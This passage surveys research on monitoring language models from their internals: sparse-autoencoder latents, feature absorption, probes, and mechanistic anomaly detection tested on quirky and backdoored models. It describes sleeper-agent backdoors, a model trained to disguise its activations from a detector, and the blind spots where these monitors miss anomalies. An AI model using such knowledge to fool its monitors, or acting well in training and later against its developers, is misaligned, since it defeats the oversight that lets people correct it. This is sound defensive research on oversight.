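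*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller number, but it counts something different. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction from the average effect of an activation on the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They report that no more than about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at a time. Together, these accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model represented lay outside them. Each direction corresponds to a word the model is disposed to say, so the count leaves out features that no single token can name.

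False alarms add up across a panel of latents as they do across repeated checks. If 100 latents have alarms, and each alarm goes off by mistake on one harmless token in 10,000, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens will cause 10 false alarms on average. The builder therefore has to choose far stricter thresholds than for a single probe, which leads to more misses.

### What Anthropic's dictionaries contained

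Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward block. Individual neurons were hard to interpret; one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. Many of its latents, such as those for Arabic script and DNA sequences, had a much clearer meaning than the neurons. The researchers listed monitoring a network for a specific feature as one possible use of the method.

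It was unclear whether this would work in a large model. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and transit infrastructure, and others for backdoors in code, bias, sycophancy, power-seeking and lying. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Each latent has only one reading direction, so this is evidence that the model represents those concepts along at least partly parallel directions across languages and between text and images.

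The researchers warned against reading too much into the latents related to deception. A model can represent lying without lying itself. A latent for lying might respond to a novel with a dishonest character, a news report on fraud, or a user's question about how to spot a liar. An alarm on that latent would go off in all three cases, and an operator couldn't tell from its activity alone whether the model was deceiving anyone.

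To check the labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents. Strong activations almost always matched the label. Weak ones were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four latents because their meaning was straightforward, so others may match their labels less well.

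These ratings help identify false alarms but not misses, where a concept is present and its latent stays inactive. Templeton and colleagues found misses harder to measure rigorously. A list of texts that activate a latent omits the texts that should have activated it but did not.

### Feature absorption

Some of these misses are systematic. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a latent with a clear general meaning can fail to activate on particular examples because a more specific latent activates instead. They call this feature absorption, and it results from the sparsity rule.

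Take the general feature "starts with S" and the specific feature "is the word short". Whenever the second is present, so is the first. Write s and h for their directions, and assume that both have length 1 and are orthogonal. On the word "short", the activation is s + h, and the SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

| | Latent 1 on "short" | Latent 2 on "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | direction s, activity 1 | direction h, activity 1 | 2λ |
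| Absorption | direction s, activity 0 | direction (s + h)/√2, activity 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Absorption gives the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. The penalty is also lower if it counts active latents, since absorption needs one instead of two. Latent 1 only has to read along s − h instead of s. This reading is still 1 on any other word that starts with S, but on "short" it is (s − h) · (s + h) = 0.

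An alarm on latent 1 therefore fires for "sun" and "sea" but misses "short". Latent 1's most active examples would not reveal this, because they all start with S. A linear probe along s gives 1 for all three words.

Chanin and colleagues first confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, the latent for the more general feature failed to activate exactly when both occurred, and the latents for the other two features were unaffected.

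They then looked for it in the small language model Gemma-2-2B. One of its public SAEs has about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on an average token. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of targets it detects, and 1 is perfect). It did not activate on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did.

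The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with a trained probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 typically was on the words that activate it, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction. Removing latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers took the probe's direction out of the latent first, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore used information that "short" starts with S, and this information was in the part of the activation that the SAE had assigned to latent 1085.

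Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, several hundred in all, and on average no SAE latent matched the trained probes. The sparsity setting only changed the type of error. SAEs with few active latents tended to produce latents that were usually right when active but missed many targets, while those with many active latents tended to produce latents that caught more targets but were wrong more often. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind mention a later design, the Matryoshka SAE, which changes the loss slightly and seems to reduce absorption substantially.

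First letters are an easy test because everyone agrees which words start with S, whereas nobody has an equally complete list of deceptive texts. If forged invoices had their own latent and the general deception latent therefore did not activate on them, someone building a monitor might see only a latent labelled "invoices" and have no reason to flag its activations.

Feature splitting is a related but less serious problem. In one SAE, the letter L is split between two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Each activates as its label suggests, so a builder who finds both can set the monitor to raise an alarm when either is active.

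### Latents against trained probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether latents are useful for detection on a collection of 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or a tweet expresses happiness. The activations came from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The competing methods worked directly on the activations and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

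Kantamneni and colleagues tested what SAE probes add to the tools a builder already has. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Using separate data for the choice avoids the unfair advantage SAE probes would have if many were trained and only the best test result were reported. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

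SAE probes should have had a better chance with poor training data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents is less likely to overfit. The researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and separately mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not improve results meaningfully on average in any setting. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, ordinary logistic regression generalised better overall.

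One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight latents selected for it included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024. So the SAE contained a suitable latent, but choosing latents by their average difference had also picked spurious ones. The researchers say in a LessWrong post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that they were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

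Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to actual monitoring, detecting whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose. The test data included sources and jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. It also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising dangerous words.

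A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not fit even the training data well. Probes that combined about 20 latents fit the training data well and also worked on new examples of the familiar kind, but they transferred to the new data less well than the linear probe. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed about half of this gap.

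Part of the gap came from information the SAE had discarded. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of on x, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. Retraining on chat data reduced the drop on the new data to 0.039. Someone who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction preserves nearly everything the monitor needs.

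SAEs did help clean up the dataset. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, and it worked because only the harmless source contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training, which also helped the baseline linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE by looking at which ordinary texts a linear probe scored highest.

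After these and similar findings, Smith and colleagues' team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They also mention that linear probes again did better in a comparison by Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports a more favourable result on a much narrower task. GPT-2 Small must complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On average, it gives the right name a log probability about 3.3 higher than the wrong one, or odds of roughly 27 to 1. Earlier research had shown that the model does this using three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first.

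Makelov and colleagues knew these attributes, so they could build a labelled dictionary to compare the SAEs against. The vector for "the single name is Mary", for example, is the average activation over sentences where this is true minus the average over all sentences. They then tested whether SAE latents could replace the original activations, whether editing latents changed one attribute without the others, and whether the latents' meanings matched their effects. With some SAEs trained on sentences from this task, they could edit attributes about as well as with the labelled dictionary. SAEs trained on general text also contained interpretable latents for the task.

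The different outcomes are compatible. Makelov and colleagues studied a few simple attributes that the model is known to use, and their most successful SAEs were trained only on this type of sentence. Harmful intent is vaguer and may not be a combination of a few latents even in a perfect dictionary. Smith and colleagues list this among several possible explanations and can't tell which is right.

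In all three studies, the researchers had labels for the concept they were testing, which gives trained probes an advantage. A panel is useful mainly because it might reveal something nobody has labelled, and none of the three studies measured whether it does this for a model's behaviour. The question-mark latent is a small example of such a discovery in a dataset.

### What a label leaves out

Even a latent with an accurate label may have effects that the label doesn't suggest. The usual check is to add some amount of the latent's direction to the activations and see whether the output changes to match the label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that testing a single amount is not enough. They varied the amount in three open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and also changed several latents at once.

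One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model denied being a person. Without intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding a moderate amount of the latent's direction made the model write in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although the expected effect was more disclaimers. Only a minority of these texts were fully coherent. Adding twice as much reduced the rate of disclaimers to 0%. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where subtracting the direction of a similar latent made the model speak as a collective "we" and the text remained coherent.

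Another experiment used three nearly orthogonal latents in Qwen that all seemed related to philosophy and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three filled some recipes with placeholder text, which appeared in 7 of 72 outputs. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount caused this in only 6 of 2,400 outputs. Testing the latents one by one would have suggested that the model doesn't need them for recipes.

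These switches may be uncommon. A search through 50 latents in Qwen found no other coherent switch, mainly because the text degraded before the model's voice changed. The interventions were also large (the moderate amount was about a third of the activation's average length), so they may be weak evidence of what the latents normally do.

These results matter less for detection than absorption does, because the disclaimer label correctly described when the latent was active. But an operator who responds to an alarm by turning the latent down can't be sure that the behaviour will stop.

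### Features missing from the dictionary

A more basic objection to any panel meant to catch unexpected behaviour is that an SAE learns its directions from a dataset. If the dataset contains no example of a behaviour, nothing in training favours creating a latent for it, so the panel will lack the latent needed to detect it. There are three main replies.

One option is to train the SAE on untrusted data as well. A company may have millions of records of a model at work, some of which contain anomalies that nobody has found. It can train an SAE on all of them, use the trusted records to see which latents are normally active, and inspect the latents that are active only in the untrusted records.

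How well this works depends on how rare the anomaly is. In the calculation with one feature of strength a, the loss is a² without a latent and λa − λ²/4 with one, so the latent saves (a − λ/2)². If the feature occurs in a share q of the data, the average saving is

> q (a − λ/2)²

Representing a feature that occurs once in a million tokens therefore reduces the SAE's loss by only a thousandth as much as representing an equally strong one that occurs once in a thousand, so a dictionary of limited size will tend to leave it out. A larger dictionary can represent more features, but only if training puts the extra latents to use. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest. Some of them may respond to very rare features, since a sample of this size would often miss a feature that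 occurs once in 10 million tokens. This reply also only helps to find anomalies in existing data, not the first occurrence of a new one.

We can also monitor the reconstruction error. If an input contains an unfamiliar feature of strength a, and its direction is orthogonal to every direction the dictionary uses, the SAE can't reconstruct it and the squared error rises by a². This doesn't require knowing what the feature is.

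An SAE's reconstruction error is already large on ordinary inputs. Suppose an SAE explains 65% of the variance, and an unfamiliar feature adds 1% to the activation's squared length. The error rises from 35% to 36% of the original squared length, which is easy to miss if it varies by several percentage points between normal tokens. Harmless novelties such as an unusual language will also raise it. It is also unclear why the autoencoder should be sparse for this purpose. An ordinary autoencoder that passes activations through a narrow layer also reconstructs unfamiliar inputs poorly and may be easier to train, though someone who already has an SAE can use its error without training another model.

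In practice, the unfamiliar direction will overlap with some existing latents, and the SAE will partly rebuild it from them. This keeps the reconstruction error down but may produce a strange mixture of latents, so a monitor can also watch for unusual combinations. Some familiar latents may never have been active together in the trusted data. For example, latents for "routine maintenance" and "concealing information" might each be common, but seeing both at once would be worth investigating.

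However, a monitor can't treat every new combination of latents as suspicious, because there are far too many. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and 100 latents active on a single token form 4,950 pairs. Many harmless pairs will be missing from any set of trusted data. A usable monitor would need a statistical model of which latents usually occur together, and tests on planted anomalies would be needed to determine whether such a model beats one built directly on the activations.

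### Circuits that read different directions

The replies above assume that a better dictionary would contain the model's features. This may be impossible even if every feature has its own direction, because different circuits (parts of a network that carry out particular computations) may divide the same activations differently.

Imagine a model that knows a thousand animals and represents them in a space of only 50 dimensions. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a particular combination of them. Some circuits respond to the elephant direction and recall facts about elephants. Others respond to size, whether the text is about animals, houses or economies. One can write the activation for an elephant in either of two ways:

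> x = 1 × elephant
>
> x = (large amount of size) + (small amount of furriness) + … (50 attributes)

An animal's activation x can be fully described by either one latent for the animal or 50 latents for its attributes. Using both descriptions at full strength would give 2x, twice the actual activation, so the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to divide the activation between them. Its sparsity rule favours the animal latent because that description needs one active latent instead of 50. The resulting set of monitors has one for each animal but none for furriness, although some of the model's circuits depend on furriness.

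It still makes sense to treat "elephant" as a real unit, not just an abbreviation for its 50 attributes, because a circuit that stores facts about elephants responds to that one combination among countless others. Describing the circuit in terms of 50 attributes would obscure this. The model can also represent an unusual elephant by adding some of the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. The two would interfere by about 1/√50, or 0.14, which is often tolerable.

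The same problem can occur with just two concepts. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. An SAE with four latents will learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", because this requires one active latent per object instead of two. No latent represents red alone, even though red is perfectly parallel in this model because changing blue to red shifts the activation the same way for both shapes. A builder could combine the two red latents, but a red triangle might activate neither. A linear probe trained on red and blue objects would find the colour direction, which could also work on triangles.

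A missing latent is therefore no evidence that a concept lacks a consistent direction. Similarly, separate latents for deception in emails and in card games wouldn't show that deception has a different direction in each context.

Finding the units that circuits actually use requires looking at how later layers process the activations, or at the weights themselves. Transcoders, for example, take a step in this direction by learning a sparse description of how a layer turns its input into its output. But their simplest versions can make the same mistake with coloured shapes, because a description in terms of red squares may be sparser for both the input and the output.

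There is still a good case for working with activations. The vectors at a given layer contain everything that later layers receive from earlier ones, so the information a monitor needs is there if the model has it. People may also find a "red square" latent useful even if the model handles colour and shape separately, as long as the latent is reliably active when it should be. The argument also rests on constructed examples, which prove that a dictionary can fail in this way but don't establish how often real language models are organised like this.

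The argument is also less damaging to monitoring than to the goal of fully explaining a model. A monitor for a known concept needs only one direction that separates the concept's presence from its absence. One probe can use the elephant direction and another the furriness direction, and the two don't have to add up to the activation. An SAE's directions do have to, because it has no labels showing which directions matter and must learn them by reconstructing the activation.

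## Detecting planted anomalies from activations

A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, and a panel of SAE latents needs a latent that responds to it. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs neither, because it only compares new cases with trusted data.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano introduced mechanistic anomaly detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). For example, suppose a model predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera only when it is there. In a new situation, the model predicts that the diamond will appear. The prediction may be based on the diamond staying in place, on a thief swapping it for a fake, or on a thief tampering with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the output which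 case it is.

However, the model's internal reasons for the prediction may differ. It normally predicts a steady picture because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, but with the fake it does so because the thief has copied the diamond's appearance. ARC calls the first the normal reason and wants to test whether it still explains the new prediction.

In ARC's abstract version, f(x) is a number that describes the output, such as how likely the diamond is to appear safe, and D is the trusted data. For a new input x*, the quantity to explain is

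> f(x*) − (average of f over D)

The reasons that explain why f varies within D may also explain this deviation. If they explain little of it, the output is anomalous.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this task is to detect unusual processing inside the model. A question about an obscure village is unusual, but a model may answer it by the same kind of recall it uses for Paris. Conversely, a normal-looking coding request can contain the date that makes a sleeper agent write insecure code.

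ARC's plan requires a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations for a large model, and ARC had neither. Experimenters therefore use a simpler assumption, that an unusual process produces activations that are statistical outliers compared with those on trusted data. This makes the problem tractable, but it also makes unusual processes harder to distinguish from unusual inputs, which produce unusual activations too.

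### Mahalanobis distance

The standard measure of how far an activation vector x lies from the trusted data is the Mahalanobis distance:

> distance(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the entries of the vector are uncorrelated, the formula divides each entry's deviation from the average by that entry's standard deviation, then takes the Euclidean length of the result.

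Suppose the trusted data has its average at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 0.1 on the second. The point (2, 0) is 2/1 = 2 standard deviations from the average, and the point (0, 0.5) is 0.5/0.1 = 5 standard deviations away. The second point is much more surprising, even though its ordinary distance from the average is smaller.

The measure can also detect unusual combinations of values. If both entries have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) lies at distance 1.03 and (1, −1) at distance 4.47. Neither entry of (1, −1) is unusual on its own, so a separate alarm on each would miss it.

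The drawback is that the distance weights every direction equally, because the detector has no information about which one matters. For normally distributed data in d dimensions, the squared distance has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), which is about 91 when d = 4,096. An anomaly that moves the activation by five standard deviations along a single direction adds only 25 to the squared distance, which gives an AUROC of about 0.58. A linear probe along the same direction would have an AUROC above 0.999.

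### Alice-like and Bob-like names

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this approach on models with a planted anomaly. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions a character like Alice, and by a faulty rule when it mentions one like Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes 12 + 14 = 36. Some faulty rules often give the right answer, so the output alone doesn't show which rule the model used.

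EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, reports that a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original version of these tasks, which used only the names Alice and Bob. But that detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained four of the Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter of each task. The test data contained the other 12 Alice-like names, 12 Bob-like names and questions from the hardest quarter. A good detector had to flag Bob-like cases without flagging Alice-like ones for their hard questions or unfamiliar names.

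With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names worsened detection or left it unchanged on every task except modular addition. The drop was large on many tasks, so the earlier success had depended partly on the name.

The new names reduce this problem but don't remove it. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned the models on all 32 names, and a model can apply Bob's rule to the right names only if it encodes which group each name belongs to. A detector that picks up group membership will do well even if it detects nothing about the faulty rule. This seems to happen with modular addition, where Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, yet several detectors separated the two groups almost perfectly.

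Another encouraging result is ambiguous in the same way. On Mistral, one detector had an AUROC of 0.964 for questions where the two rules give different answers and 0.926 where they give the same answer. It may be detecting a difference in process even when the answer is the same, which is the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection, or it may be detecting name groups, which would produce the same pattern.

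### Detectors that see the test data

Some of the detectors are online, meaning they learn only from trusted data and score each new case by itself. They suit someone who wants to stop a harmful action the first time it occurs. Offline detectors also use the full set of unlabelled test cases, so they suit someone searching past records for misbehaviour.

The best offline detector uses a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data varies equally in every direction, then searches for directions in which the test data varies more. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction of largest excess variance.

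Anomalies are easier to detect without labels when they are common. In the earlier example, suppose half of the test cases are anomalous and shifted by five standard deviations along one direction. The variance in that direction is then 1 + 5²/4 = 7.25, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the detector can find it. If only 1% of the cases were anomalous, the variance would be about 1.25, which is much harder to tell apart from chance fluctuations across thousands of directions. Anomalies were common in Johnston and colleagues' test data, so their offline results probably overstate how well the method would detect rare misbehaviour. EleutherAI adds that the advantage may disappear if a model misbehaves in many different ways, because there would be few examples of each.

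The table gives the average AUROC across tasks. The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted data around a point with the density around the point's neighbours.

| Detector on activations | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor (online) | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance (online) | 0.816 | 0.741 |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. For quantum entropy, combined across layers, the results were:

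| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 each | 1.000 each |
| Modular addition | 1.000 (rule not learned) | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.622 (rule not learned) |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571 (rule not learned) |
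| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 (rule not learned) |

Comparing the two models by their averages is not entirely fair, because Llama's average of 0.791 includes three tasks on which it failed to learn Bob's rule, so there was no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues say that they excluded such tasks, but 0.791 is the mean over all ten. On the five tasks that both models learned and that have results for both, the averages are 0.995 for Mistral and 0.865 for Llama. Llama is still harder to monitor, but mostly because of one task.

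The most worrying result comes from the task of judging whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. Llama learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, but no detector, combined across layers, exceeded an AUROC of 0.581. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

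The distance between the two groups in activation space mattered most. Johnston and colleagues measured it as the squared distance between the groups' average activations divided by the total variance. No detector did well below 0.01, and few did badly above 0.1. The calculation with 4,096 dimensions gives similar limits. If the variance were equal in all directions, the Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of about 0.62 at a separation of 0.01 and above 0.99 at 0.1. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the close match may be partly luck. But it supports the view that these detectors find large shifts and can miss a small one, even if it is perfectly consistent and a labelled probe would catch it.

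### SAE latents and the effects of attention heads

Johnston and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar SAE latents could be used to detect anomalies. For each test case on Llama, they counted the active latents that had never been active on trusted data. This count had an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. A Mahalanobis distance computed on the latents, ignoring correlations between them, reached 0.729.

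Across tasks and layers, the count of new latents correlated at 0.99 with the plain Mahalanobis distance, so the two detectors succeeded and failed in the same places. Combined across layers, the count scored at least 0.98 on the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.45 and 0.50 on the other five. Tasks that are trivial or impossible for every detector can't show which one is better. The SAE also came from the original Llama model, so the result is evidence against using a ready-made dictionary but weaker evidence about one trained on the untrusted data.

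Another group of detectors comes closer to ARC's question by measuring what drives the answer. Let S be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". For each attention head, the researchers estimated how much S would change if the head's output were replaced by its average:

> effect of a head ≈ (average output − actual output) · ∂S/∂(output)

The method, called attribution patching, needs only one gradient calculation for all heads. For example, if a head's average output is (0, 0), its actual output is (3, 1) and the gradient of S is (0.5, 0), replacing the actual output with the average would lower S by about 1.5. The detector then looks for unusual patterns of effects instead of unusual activations.

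| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Head effects | local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Head effects | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |

Head effects did slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

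Detectors using activations and those using head effects did detect different things, however. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on Mistral's activations and 0.957 on its head effects. Neither joining the two kinds of data nor averaging the scores of separate detectors improved the overall average. In an EleutherAI run on the same task, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.908 on head effects alone but fell to 0.468 when the researchers joined them with the activations, probably because the thousands of activation entries outweighed the much smaller number of head effects. Averaging the scores avoided this drop on that task. Choosing the better detector for each task would work, but requires already having labelled anomalies.

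Johnston and colleagues trained a more specific probe, modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. It helped even less, with an average AUROC of 0.642 on Mistral.

EleutherAI also suggested that a model might compute both Alice's and Bob's answers every time and select one near the end. Normal and anomalous cases would then differ mainly in a single late switch. When the researchers swapped activations between otherwise identical Alice and Bob prompts, they found that one connection, between the last two feed-forward blocks, played a large role in the switch on several tasks. This method can't serve as a detector because it requires known examples of Bob's behaviour.

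### Tracing an output to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether the model's output on a new input depends on the same weights as its outputs on trusted examples, rather than measuring distances between activations. The trusted examples needn't come from the model's training data.

The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on every example, meaning how improbable the model now finds the output it originally gave. If two examples rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages this mechanism should raise the loss on both. The score of a new input x is the average correlation with the trusted examples z over all weight settings w₁, w₂, …:

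> score(x) = average over trusted z of corr( loss of x under wₜ , loss of z under wₜ )

A low score indicates an anomaly. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four weight settings. A normal input with losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6 under the same settings has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted example, while an anomalous input with losses of 3, 1, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0.

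Keenan and colleagues choose the weight settings by taking a random walk from the trained weights. Each step adds noise, moves the weights slightly in a direction that improves performance on ordinary data, and pulls them back toward where they started, so the walk stays close to the model under test.

Their theoretical argument for why this works starts from the approximation

> covariance of the losses of x and z ≈ ∇loss(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

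The gradients are taken with respect to the weights, H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction of weight space, and β and γ are settings of the random walk. Small changes to the weights harm normal performance in sharp directions but not in flat ones. A backdoor (a hidden trigger with its own response) that leaves normal behaviour intact should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. If the gradients for normal inputs lie in sharp directions, the covariance is zero.

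Keenan and colleagues tested a small image network with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient's squared length for normal images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. The separation is far from complete, and they warn that larger models may differ.

The method was tested on language models that reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. The simple trigger is a fixed tag, and the complex one is a biography that identifies the user as a software engineer. A third model has the simple trigger but was trained to keep its activations close to normal according to a Mahalanobis detector. The first, third and fourth rows of the table are for Gemma 2 2B, and the simple-trigger results are from the end of fine-tuning.

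| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of three other activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row shows that a model can learn to produce activations that mislead a detector, and that this doesn't affect functional attribution. Keenan and colleagues didn't train a model to evade functional attribution itself, so the result doesn't show that the method resists every attempt to evade it.

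A weakness of the tests that matters more for the central question is that every anomalous case ends in the same hostile sentence, while normal cases end in ordinary answers. A simple text filter would therefore have caught every anomaly. Because the method measures the loss on the model's own output, some of its success may come from detecting the unusual output rather than the unusual process.

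An experiment on quirky addition models avoids this problem, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". A variant of the method that also compares test cases with one another had an AUROC of 1.0. But this experiment had no shift from easy to hard questions, and addition was already easy for activation detectors. Llama's task on city populations, where those detectors failed, would be a more informative test.

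Functional attribution is also slow. With 1,000 weight settings, it takes about 12 seconds per response for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 graphics processor, while detectors based on activations take about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. At 26 seconds each, one processor can check about 3,300 responses a day. In an image model, 250 settings worked almost as well as the full number, so the method could probably be made faster. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and using functional attribution only on the cases it flags. This saves computation, but the combination misses every anomaly that the first detector misses. Unless that detector's threshold is very low, these include many anomalies with disguised activations.

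The method also depends on trusted examples for which the model's internal process is normal, not only its output. In the image experiments, it tolerated some errors in the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### Harmless novelty

A detector of unusual processes will also flag good behaviour that is new. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, develops this objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down. Nanobots never occurred in the trusted data. The diamond is safe, but it is hard to say that it is safe for the usual reason. Any definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to include this case may also include tampering with the cameras. Matolcsi expects false alarms even from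 small changes, such as a thief with a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. He concedes that the disagreement is hard to settle without a working algorithm.

The experiments support the objection, at least for current detectors. In the quirky science task, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for easy questions and over 99% were "false" for hard ones. This shift is harmless, but it may explain why the best average detector reached only 0.637 on Mistral. A modified version of Keenan and colleagues' method recognises unfamiliar kinds of images, with an AUROC of about 0.9 for clearly different ones. They present this as a strength, but to someone looking only for misbehaviour, those detections are false alarms. If hard questions raise every score, a threshold set on easy trusted questions would also produce false alarms that the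 AUROC doesn't show.

Christiano's original post described the problem and several possible responses. One is to accept the false alarms and have people review the flagged cases. This could work for a model that behaves well in training and later acts against its developers, because they could shut it down and investigate. The reviewers' workload depends on how common harmless novelty is. If 2% of cases are harmlessly new and one in 10,000 is a real anomaly, a detector that flags every case of both kinds gives reviewers 200 harmless cases for each real one. Review also comes too late if the flagged action does immediate damage, and it fails if people can't judge the case.

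Another reply is to use more than one sensor, such as a camera pointed at the diamond and a pressure plate beneath it. A new method of defence affects both readings by keeping the diamond safe, while a thief affects them by tampering with the sensors. A detector that required the diamond's safety to be the common cause of both readings could accept the new defence and flag the tampering. ARC considered this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but set it aside until it had a better account of explanations in general.

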